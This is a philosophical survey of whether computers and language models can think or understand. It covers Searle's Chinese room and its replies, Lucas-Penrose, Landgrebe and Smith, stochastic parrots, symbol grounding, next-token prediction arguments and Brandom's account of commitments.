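The Chinese room is meant to support premise 3. Chalmers attacked the argument's form with a parody: recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is to assume that what is true of a written program is also true of a machine running it, which is a physical object with causes and effects. Searle's answer, which goes beyond his three premises, is that any further powers a machine gets from its materials have nothing to do with the program, because the same program could run on materials that lack them. Similarly, someone who follows a cake recipe with sand doesn't get a cake. The disagreement is therefore about whether the causal pattern shared by every machine running the program is enough for thought, though it is not enough for crumbliness.

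In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed Searle's Chinese room scenario as science fiction, because no program came close to conversing like a native speaker. Language models have made that objection obsolete, but their success doesn't count against Searle's argument, which already assumed that the program's answers were perfect.

### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, Searle does only the job of a computer's processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system in the room, including the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise all of it, do every step in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

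This answer assumes that if a man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that this doesn't follow. Part of a cricketer's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a ball, even if the cricketer couldn't solve them on paper. David Cole made a similar point. Suppose people ask the memorised program, in Chinese, where it lives and what it had for breakfast. The answers will express beliefs and memories that Searle doesn't have. One program could even answer in both Chinese and Korean, describing different memories in each language and denying in each that it knows the other. If anyone understands these questions, it isn't Searle, so we can't learn whether anyone does from his report that he understands nothing.

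Searle had considered whether there could be a second understander in his head and found the idea absurd. He wrote that the part of him that handles English knows the stories are about restaurants, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also argued that his opponents were assuming what they had to prove, because their only reason to believe in a second understander was that the answers were right. If having the right inputs and outputs and a program connecting them were enough, he argued, even a stomach might understand something, since we can describe digestion as information processing.

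Searle is right that the systems reply gives no positive reason to think that the room understands Chinese. But he was trying to prove that it doesn't, and for that he needs more than the man's report and a feeling that paper and rules can't understand anything. That feeling may be a poor guide. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does make such waves, but their frequency is far too low to see. The Chinese room is similarly slow. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion steps of arithmetic to produce one token. At one step a second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to do them. The comparison shows that we might easily miss the room's understanding if it had any, though not that it has any.

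### Robots and simulated brains

Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. They propose putting the computer in a robot that can see hamburgers through a camera and pick them up. Searle noticed that they thereby concede that manipulating symbols is not enough, since they add causal connections to the world. He then argued that these connections wouldn't produce understanding. If some of the symbols entering his room came from the robot's camera, and some of those he handed out moved its arms, he wouldn't know it and would still only be matching shapes.

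Jerry Fodor, one of the main developers of the computational theory of mind, agreed in 1980 that running the right program was not enough. He objected only to the last part of Searle's answer. He argued that a man matching shapes inside the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between a symbol and a hamburger, but it doesn't follow that every link is wrong. Many philosophers now think that states get their content partly from their connections to things in the world. For example, a state can be about kiwis because it is connected in the right way to the presence of kiwis. If these philosophers are correct, a robot could think because of its program and its connections together, even if Searle is right that a program alone is not enough.

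In the brain simulator reply, Searle's opponents imagine a program that reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought this odd, because they had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. In his version, the man in the room operates a huge system of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. He follows rules about which valves to turn, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the system copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause thought.

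The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument no longer rests on Searle's own ignorance of Chinese, because the man is only turning valves. Readers have to decide whether a vast system of pipes could understand something, with little besides intuition to guide them. Anyone who accepts that a person would keep thinking while surgeons replaced their neurons with chips has a reason to say that the pipes could understand.

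Philosophers still disagree about whether the Chinese room argument is sound. Julian Baggini wrote in 2009 that many believe functionalism never recovered from it, while Daniel Dennett called it "clearly a fallacious and misleading argument". It fails as a proof, because what the man understands doesn't show what the whole system understands. But Searle was right to demand an explanation of what gives a running program's states their content, and the fact that its answers are correct doesn't explain this.

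### Simulated storms and real proofs

Searle also had a simpler argument. A computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and a simulation of lactation doesn't produce milk. He saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything either.

Defenders can answer that a simulation is sometimes the real thing, as they do about simulated adding machines. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) gives the example of a program that composes in the style of Bach. The music may be poor, but the program really does write it. Similarly, if a program simulating a mathematician prints a valid proof, the proof is real.

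These examples show only that the product is real, not that the machine reasoned to produce it. A proof would be just as valid if the wind had scratched it in the sand by chance, but nobody would say that the wind had reasoned. Searle accepts that his desk calculator can calculate, but denies that it has any idea what "4" means. Fred Dretske went further and denied that calculators add at all. He thought that people do the adding and use calculators as tools. He also thought that a state has content only if it has the right history, which natural selection or learning can provide. By this standard, a pocket calculator's states have no content, but a learning machine's states might. Brandom is stricter, since he thinks that a label acquired through training is still only a label.

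The rainstorm comparison has the same weakness as Harnad's hurricane, since it works only if understanding depends on a particular substance. Copeland also noticed that Searle, who warns against assuming that a simulation has every property of the thing it simulates, makes the opposite mistake of assuming that the thing lacks whatever the simulation lacks. If a man works through a neural network's calculations by hand without understanding Chinese, it doesn't follow that the network he is simulating doesn't understand it.

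### The triviality objection

In the 1990s Searle began to argue that the computational view of the mind had no clear meaning. Physics describes voltages, not ones and zeros, so he thought that something computes only if an observer interprets it that way. An ingenious enough observer could interpret almost anything as running any program, and Searle's example was a wall running the word processor WordStar. If computing depends on an observer and thinking doesn't, thinking can't be a kind of computing.

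Georges Rey rejected the first step because a property can be absent from physics without depending on an observer. Physicists have no definition of a heart, for example, but whether an animal has one does not depend on who is observing it.

Chalmers's reply to the wall is that a computation also fixes what would have happened under other conditions, but he showed in 1996 that this condition is too easy to meet if a program's state is just a single item on a list. Suppose that a rock contains a "clock", a part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a "dial", a part that stays in one position but could have been in others. With the right labels for the combinations of clock and dial, the rock meets every condition for running any simple program that takes no input, including the conditions about runs that never happen. Chalmers therefore also requires each component of the program's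 state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system.

Tim Maudlin raised a problem for this reply in 1989 with an imaginary computer made of water troughs. Much of its machinery would move only if the input were different. If that machinery is jammed, the computer no longer runs the program, even though everything that happens during the run stays the same. It is hard to believe that pain could depend on machinery that never moves. Understanding is different, because someone who understands a story could have answered questions that nobody asked. So Maudlin's machine is a bigger problem for computational theories of feeling than for those of thought.

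### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Searle was willing to suppose that a program could behave exactly like a person, but other critics argue that no program could. The philosopher John Lucas published one such argument in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two books, in 1989 and 1994.

They rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules of proof, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F is consistent, it can't prove G, which means that G is true. Lucas and Penrose argue roughly as follows:

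1. Suppose that a mathematician's mind is a computer. Then some formal system F proves exactly what the mathematician can come to know.
2. If F is consistent, F cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician knows something that F can't prove, which contradicts step 1.

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, doubts step 3, as many logicians do. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that much too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to describe all of his own mathematical reasoning, so he would need to be sure that this reasoning could never lead to a contradiction. People have been wrong about the consistency of their own reasoning. Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years building a system of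 logic for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him in a letter that it contradicted itself.

Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so the argument should be about what they would accept after careful reflection. This makes their consistency more plausible, but doesn't prove it. C. H. Whiteley drew a parallel in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradicting themselves, but that hardly shows that the rest of us have a power beyond any machine.

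Turing had seen another limit to this kind of argument in 1947. Theorems like Gödel's restrict machines that never make mistakes, and he thought a machine might have to be fallible to be intelligent.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

Defenders of machine thought often point to the brain's complexity to explain how simple parts could produce a mind. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith treat it as the reason why nobody will ever engineer one. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, examines their argument in detail. Its core is this:

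1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate, in software, the brain system that produces it.
2. To emulate that system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system that well.
5. So human-level artificial intelligence is impossible.

They use "complex" in a demanding sense, and Simon lists seven features that they attribute to such systems. The system's elements come and go, and interact differently depending on what they are. Several physical forces act at once. Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps changing. Averaging over its possible states doesn't reveal its path, and tiny differences at the start can become large ones later. A system with only the last of these features may still be manageable.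 The motion of several bodies under gravity can be chaotic, but NASA still hit an asteroid seven million miles away and changed its course.

Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving one. They show at most that no known mathematics can model a complex system well enough, and they cite the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that none ever will. He also doubts that an AI needs a perfect model. People drive cars and hold conversations with a very incomplete picture of the world, and a machine only has to do about as well as people do.

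Premise 1 is even harder to defend. People built steam engines without being able to model all the turbulence inside them. Similarly, developers build language models without copying a brain or being able to predict in detail what the models will write.

Landgrebe and Smith also make an argument that doesn't depend on what engineers can build. Humans cope with complex systems, such as the weather and other people. If our brains were computers, they argue, we could cope only by modelling these systems accurately, which is impossible. They conclude that our brains are not computers. Simon replies that the argument depends on what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models, people don't cope, since nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead. If it means getting by, rough calculations might be enough.

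He finds a similar ambiguity in the word "emulate". Complexity may prevent anyone from predicting what a particular brain will do next, but that doesn't rule out building something that works the way brains generally do. He also points out that computer programs such as the Game of Life can also be complex, so unpredictability doesn't set brains apart from computers.

Language models have already weakened part of the book's case. Landgrebe and Smith regard mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation, and they gave missing a pun as an example of how machines fail. ChatGPT came out a few months later. Today's language models can talk at length about almost anything and explain puns, although Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the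 models still fail in some conversations.

### Living bodies and consciousness

Searle called his view "biological naturalism". He thought that the brain causes thought much as other organs cause digestion or lactation. He allowed that beings without neurons, such as Martians with a different chemistry, might also think. But he never identified which of the brain's causal powers matter, so we can't use his view to check whether a new kind of machine has them. Margaret Boden objected that, as far as anyone understands the brain, what matters for psychology is the information neurons carry, not their biochemistry.

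The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem about evolution. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so if a creature could behave in exactly the same way without understanding, it is puzzling why understanding evolved. This is not a serious difficulty for Searle. A propeller would also get an animal through the air, but evolution produced wings because wings were within its reach. Understanding may likewise be how brains happen to produce intelligent behaviour, even if there are other ways.

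The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that we can separate a computer's program from its hardware, but can't separate what a brain does from what it is in the same way. A neuron's activity depends on its chemistry and metabolism, and also changes its structure. Brains also have to keep a body alive, so much of what they predict and control is the body's own condition, such as its heartbeat. Seth suspects that experience grows out of this self-regulation, in which case a machine that isn't alive probably has none. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defended a middle position called "biological computationalism" in 2025. They think brains compute, but in a way that is inseparable from their physical makeup, so a conscious machine might need a new kind of hardware and not just a better program.

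These arguments all concern consciousness, which Seth distinguishes from intelligence. In a 2026 essay, *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, he warns against assuming that the two must go together in machines because they do in people. His view therefore allows for a machine that solves problems and draws inferences but feels nothing.

To conclude that such a machine doesn't think, we would also have to assume that thinking requires consciousness. Searle believed something close to this, that a state is really about something only if it could become conscious. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is in France meets this condition because the person could wake up and think about it, but a state of a machine that could never be conscious doesn't.

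The condition is hard to reconcile with much of cognitive science. When you hear a sentence, your brain works out its grammatical structure in steps you can't become aware of. Many psychologists describe these steps as operations on representations, which have content. Searle has to say that they are merely brain processes that aren't about anything. Stanford Law School's *Can Machines Think?*, an essay from 2026, connects human understanding with consciousness and bodily experience, but also with unconscious perception and memory. If much of human understanding is unconscious, a machine's lack of consciousness is not enough to show that it understands nothing.

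A body could also matter to thought for reasons unrelated to feeling. Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, argued from the 1960s onwards that human understanding depends on practical skills and a background familiarity with the world that nobody can write down as rules. This was a powerful objection to programs like Schank's, which relied entirely on knowledge that people had written down. It is weaker against machines that learn from examples. Even if some of these skills require a body, a robot might acquire them without being alive.

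## The view that predicting text cannot produce understanding

Someone can reject Searle's argument and still think that the way language models learn keeps them from understanding anything. On this view, a machine that dealt with things as well as words might come to understand both, but a machine that has only learned to predict text understands neither, because it has dealt only with words.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

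The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue for this view in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They use "form" for whatever is observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and "meaning" for the relation between forms and something outside language, typically what a speaker is trying to get across. When you ask a friend to open the window, your request concerns a real window, and your friend understands you by working out from your words what you want. A language model trains on forms alone, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how forms relate to anything else.

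In Bender and Koller's example, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable, and a hyper-intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict what the second person will reply to the first. One day it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. It handles small talk well, and even when the first islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, a vague compliment is an adequate reply. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks, so it has no idea what to suggest.

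The story includes a prediction that a system that has learned only form will reveal its lack of understanding when something new happens. As *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, recalls, Bender and Koller wrote that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". That same year, OpenAI's GPT-3, which had no post-training, could add two-digit numbers. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about bears. A defender can point out that chatbots were trained on survival guides, while the octopus had only overheard two people chatting. But the defender then concedes that a system given enough form can learn to do a lot of what seemed to require meaning.

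The story is also meant to show that, in principle, the octopus would not mean anything by "bear", even if it saved the islander's life. Good conversation can't refute this claim, just as it can't refute the Chinese room argument. But the claim depends on the doubtful premise that text carries no information about how words relate to things. *Understanding AI* (2024) replies that large amounts of text mirror the world, and that language models therefore understand language in an elementary sense. People write about wet streets after rain because rain wets streets, so a learner can pick up something true about rain from words alone.

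*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) gives an account of how this learning works. A dropped glass is more likely to break on tiles than on carpet, so to predict the next words in a story about one, a model has to learn that the floor makes a difference and that, say, the colour of the glass doesn't. Pietsch likens this to an experimenter who varies one condition at a time. The comparison is a little generous, because an experimenter chooses what to vary, while a model in pretraining doesn't choose its texts. For example, ice cream and drowning may appear in the same news reports only because both are common in summer. To learn that neither causes the other, the model needs texts by people who have already worked that out.

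### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its slogan, "stochastic parrots". Much of the paper is about the harms of ever larger models, such as biased text, and it discusses understanding partly to warn that people will trust fluent text too much. It distinguishes form, which is the text in the training data, from meaning, which is what one person intends to convey to another, given what each knows about the other. According to the paper, a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they usually combine. The paper argues that any coherence comes from readers, who are so used to looking for an intention behind words that they find one even when nobody had it.

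Some evidence at the time supported this view. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined the language model BERT, which had scored 77% on a test of understanding arguments, almost as well as untrained people. They found that it relied on clues such as the word "not", which happened to appear more often in right answers. When they rebalanced the test so that these clues no longer helped, its score fell to chance.

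The paper goes further and says that a language model's text has no basis in communicative intent or in any model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine can't do this. That may be a reason to doubt that the machine intends to communicate, but it doesn't rule out a model of the world. Researchers can investigate directly whether a network has one by examining what is inside it.

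In lecture slides, Bender (2026) still uses the octopus example and the distinction between form and meaning, and says that comparisons with children are misleading because children learn language in rich social situations. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports that she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using a model to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a model's answers, unlike the toy's, depend on the question and are right far more often than random ones. Bender may mean that training doesn't reward truth as such, which is roughly right for pretraining but not for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

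### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Looking up a symbol would lead only to more symbols. Someone who already speaks another language might decipher them, as people have done with ancient scripts, by using what they know about the world and what people tend to write about. Someone learning a first language would have no such help. Harnad treats a symbol's form as its arbitrary shape and its meaning as a connection to things. That connection must belong to the system itself, unlike the meaning of the words in a book, which depends on a reader.

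Harnad thought a system could solve the problem by learning to recognise horses through its senses and attaching the word "horse" to that ability. Once it had learned some words this way, it could learn others by description. If it can recognise horses and stripes, you can tell it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and it should recognise the first zebra it meets. It might not need many words to start with, because in 2016 Harnad and his colleagues calculated that about 1% of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the others.

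In 1990, Harnad was criticising programs that followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He proposed neural networks as the part of a system that would learn to recognise horses. But language models trained only on text don't learn by perceiving horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate the grounding problem in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, asking whether the vectors inside such a model are ever about dogs, uranium or rainstorms.

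Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, says that ChatGPT does not understand, but that nobody knows how it does so well without understanding. One of his hunches is that, at a large enough scale, sentences come to resemble what they describe. Others use a similar idea, that text mirrors the world, to argue that models do understand. Harnad disagrees because he thinks a model's words depend on the senses and actions of the people who wrote its training text.

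### Reference through other speakers

However, depending on other people is not obviously a defect, because we know most of what we talk about only through others. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that you can talk about Richard Feynman even if all you know is that he was a physicist. You can even be mostly wrong about the person you're talking about. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind found first, but they are still talking about Peano. Their use of the name goes back through other speakers to the people who named him.

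Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words could refer to things through the people who wrote the text it learned from. For example, a model gets the name "Feynman" from text by people whose use of the name goes back to Feynman. According to Millière and Buckner, the argument works only if the model counts as part of the community that uses the name.

Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If you hear about Napoleon and give his name to your pet aardvark, you are not referring to the emperor when you call the aardvark by that name. Language models may have no intentions. Steffen Koch argued in 2025 that their design serves the same purpose as this intention, because training makes them continue the patterns of use in their data. Jessica Pepp dropped the requirement and argued that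 mechanical repetition can pass on a reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compared models to cultural technologies whose output inherits its meaning from the people who wrote the training text. But they noticed that a model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and invent a name for one of its parts. That name can't have inherited its reference, because nobody has used it before. They suggested that we could credit the model with an intention if that gives the most workable explanation of what it does.

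These replies make it doubtful that a model's sentences are meaningless, but they do much less to show that the model understands them. A sentence about Feynman in a printed encyclopaedia refers to Feynman, even though the encyclopaedia understands nothing. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a model's output can have linguistic meaning because it follows the patterns of real language use, but to communicate, the model would also need something it intends to say.

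### Meaning from relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. Nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine, but you understand the phrase because you know what such a machine would do and perhaps why physicists say there can't be one. "Justice" is similar, since there is no object to point to. People use these concepts when they write, so text contains a great deal of evidence about how the concepts relate, and a language model could learn those relations from text alone.

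This works better for "justice" than for "red". But people blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is more like red than like blue, which suggests that words alone can teach a surprising amount about colour. A sceptic can answer that blind people connect many other words with things they touch and hear, and that a model trained only on text has no such experience to connect words with.

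Millière and Buckner list several other problems. If a concept's meaning depends on all its relations, learning that whales are mammals slightly changes the meaning of "whale", "mammal" and everything connected with them, so perhaps no two people ever mean the same thing. This problem for the theory is no greater for models than for people. The requirements set by Ned Block, whose version of the theory Piantadosi and Hill draw on, are more relevant to models. He included the role that concepts play between perception and action, and he also required concepts to be used in inferences. A model might have learned which sentences tend to occur together without inferring one from another, and we could find out only with evidence from trained models.

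### Images and tools

The argument about training on text alone applies less and less to current systems, because many models also train on images, and many can run code, search the web or operate other software. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning from data that included more than form. They thought a model trained only on Java source code couldn't learn what the programs do, because it never saw what any program produced from a given input. A coding agent writes a program, runs it and reads the result, so by their standard it has some access to what the code means.

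A model that learns to match the word "horse" with photographs of horses has begun to do what Harnad proposed in 1990. But in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) says that sensory input isn't enough without action. He requires a robot whose abilities with words and things are indistinguishable from those of any normal human being. This is a sensible test of whether a machine matches people, but it seems too strict as a condition for understanding any word at all. People who have hardly been able to move since birth can still learn to understand language.

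Coelho Mollo and Millière think that post-training might allow even a text-only model to have internal states that are about the world. On the theory they favour, a state is about the world only if it has the function of carrying information about the world, and predicting text seems to give a state no function beyond tracking text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, as Millière and Buckner report, that later training on people's preferences can supply the missing function. This is plausible when people prefer true answers, but less so when they only prefer answers that sound good.

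### What the training objective shows

A short argument often made against language models is that they can't reason because they only predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy" and find two mistakes in it. It ignores post-training, which optimises models for other things. It also treats a system's training objective as a complete description of what the system does. A model could predict the last line of a proof by recalling a common phrase or by working through the proof, and it would be predicting the next token in both cases.

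Bender and Koller avoid this mistake because they argue from the information in the training data, which can limit what a system learns. Pointing out the mistake does not show that any model reasons.

A simple sum shows how much the objective can tell us. Suppose a training text contains "347 + 586 =" followed by the answer, 933, and that the answer is a single token. A model that knows only that the answer is a whole number below 1,000 might give all 1,000 possibilities the same probability. Its loss is then −log₂(1/1,000), or about 10 bits. (Using base 2 instead of the natural logarithm gives the loss in bits, and one bit is the loss for giving the right token a probability of one half.) A model that can work out more has fewer answers to choose from:

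| What the model works out | Answers left | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer is below 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.97 |
| 7 + 6 ends in 3, so the answer does too | 100 | 6.64 |
| It also estimates that the answer is in the 900s | 10 | 3.32 |
| It adds correctly and is certain | 1 | 0 |

A model can therefore lower its loss by learning to add, but also by learning shortcuts that don't amount to adding. The further reduction from learning to add may be tiny. If such sums made up one token in a million, learning to do them perfectly would reduce the average loss by only about 0.00001 bits per token.

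Training doesn't always produce the abilities that would lower a model's loss. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers reported that GPT-3, when given worked examples in its prompt, got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones, but only about 9% of five-digit ones. A correct method of addition would have lowered the loss on the longer sums too, but training hadn't produced one that worked reliably.

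The loss can even reward knowledge that the text's writers didn't have. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors writing case notes about a new disease they don't understand. They record only that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. To predict the fever before reading about it, a model would need something like a theory of the disease. As with the sums, it is an open question whether training would find that theory.

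### The argument that people are predictors too

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people who dismiss AI as a next-token predictor are confusing levels of description. At the outermost level, evolution set up the learning process in people, and AI companies set it up in AI. The next level is the learning itself. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver next and adjusts its connections to predict better, much as training adjusts a model's weights. In people, this learning produces knowledge, such as that tigers pounce, and methods, such as carrying the one when adding. Alexander thinks training probably produces the same sort of thing in AI.

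The lowest level consists of the mechanisms, which can be very strange. Alexander describes research at Anthropic into how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents quantities such as its position in the line on helix-like curves in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves. Prediction training produced this mechanism, but no one could have inferred it from a description of the training task. Alexander says that people are also predictors at the level where AI is one, and that at the level where a person is just doing a sum, AI isn't merely predicting either.

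The evolutionary part of this argument is hard to dispute. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, but it produced brains that can do mathematics and even choose celibacy. A process can therefore produce thinkers without rewarding thought for its own sake, so the fact that a model was trained to predict text doesn't show that it cannot think.

The claim that people are also predictors is less secure, and Alexander calls the analogy close but not exact. Predictive coding is an influential theory of the brain, but people also learn from reward and pain, and it is not clear that prediction explains all of that. Brains also predict a different kind of input. The sight of a tiger comes from the tiger, while the word "tiger" that a language model predicts comes from a person writing about one. This difference worries Harnad, and Alexander leaves it for another essay.

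People also learn by acting. If you step to one side, you see something new and learn what your step did, but nothing a model does in pretraining changes the next token of the text. A base model's output is a random draw from its predictions of the next token, whereas you don't answer a question about the time by reporting what you expect to hear next. Any of these differences might affect how well a model understands what it reads, so the parallel with people can't show that a model understands as they do.

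### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a different objection. In 2023 he argued that a system that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere from which it can't come out right, and that these errors are independent. For an answer of n tokens,

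probability of a correct answer = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, the probability that a 500-token answer is correct is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A model might misread one question in ten, get 10% of its tokens wrong on those questions, and make no errors on the rest. Its average error rate would still be 1% per token, but 90% of its answers would be right.

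The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. If the model repairs 99 out of every 100 errors, and the rest are independent, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.01%, and about 95% of 500-token answers come out right. Models trained by reinforcement learning often correct their working, and a coding agent can run its program to find mistakes. If 1% of tokens independently ruined a program, a 5,000-token program would practically never work, but AGI Friday judged in 2026 that a week with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would get more software work done than a week with a full-time junior developer.

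Dependence between tokens can also make errors more likely. Muru Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes gave a wrong answer and then justified it with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as wrong. Early mistakes can therefore lead to more, but how often this happens has to be measured and can't be deduced from the fact that the models write one token at a time. In any case, the argument is about reliability, which is different from understanding. A person who had to dictate an essay without going back would also make more mistakes, but would understand the subject just as well.

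### What next-token training can fail to teach

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argued in 2024 that LeCun's kind of argument overlooks a deeper problem, which arises during training. They built a puzzle in which several paths lead away from a starting point. The model receives a jumbled list of the links and the endpoint of one path, and has to write out that path from the start. Only the first step is hard, because the model must look ahead to see which path leads to that endpoint. After that, it can follow the links.

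In ordinary next-token training, the model sees the correct text up to the token it has to predict. After the first step, it can therefore find each point by looking up the link from the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models learned to do this but never learned to choose the right path. When there were two paths, they chose correctly about half the time. Writing the path backwards from the goal made the puzzle easy, because no step required looking ahead.

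Later work narrowed the conclusion. Arvid Frydenlund showed the same year that models could learn the puzzle with ordinary next-token training if the examples took a different form, such as the same graph with different goals. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model to predict an additional token beyond the next one, which somewhat favors planning ahead. Reinforcement learning removes the particular shortcut that Bachmann and Nagarajan found, because the model has to continue from its own first step and gets no reward if it chose the wrong path. However, this doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to choose the right one.

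## The view that a thinker must answer to reasons

A model's words could refer to real things without amounting to claims about them. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model can refer successfully and still produce false or unstable statements. He asks instead whether a model commits itself to anything and can answer for it. In Brandom's detailed theory of what that would take, people differ from parrots because they are responsible for what they say and believe, and others can ask them for reasons.

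### Commitments and entitlements

When you judge that a coin is solid copper, you take on what Brandom calls a commitment, and others come with it. You are also committed to the coin's conducting electricity, even if that never crossed your mind, and you have ruled out its being aluminium. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain in *The Testimony Gap* that these links work differently for things and for thinkers. A coin can't be both solid copper and solid aluminium, but a person can say that it is, though they shouldn't. Brandom (2014) traces this idea of commitment to Kant, who thought that people are responsible for their judgements as they are for their actions, and that applying a concept binds whoever applies it.

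You can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. If you called a coin copper because of its colour, a friend could object that many copper-coloured coins are steel underneath. You would then need to give a better reason or withdraw the claim. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) discusses two more examples. Anyone who claims that a figure is rectangular is also committed to its being a polygon, and nothing they learn later can change that. A red sky in the morning only entitles a sailor to expect a storm, and a rising barometer can cancel the entitlement. New information can overturn most everyday reasoning in the same way.

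According to Brandom, understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to it and what is incompatible with it. These commitments include actions. Sparrow and Flenady repeat his example of a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. The child says the right words but doesn't yet understand them.

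People can hold one another to their commitments only if they keep track of them, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. Suppose Ana tells Ben that the last train leaves at eleven. Ben notes that she is committed to this claim. If he thinks she checked the timetable, he also treats her as entitled to it, and he can use it as a premise to conclude that they need to leave the party by half past ten. If someone asks how he knows, he can refer them to Ana. If Ana later says that she will take the midnight train, he can tell her that she must give up one of the two claims. Each person keeps their own score, so a guest who knows that the timetable changed yesterday will attribute the same commitment to Ana but not the entitlement.

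In a 2018 interview published as *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle of Explosion* (Frápolli and Wischin, 2019), Brandom said that a sharp line separates creatures that do this from creatures that don't. He accepted that some apes treat one another's behaviour as appropriate or inappropriate, but saw no evidence that they track commitments and entitlements separately.

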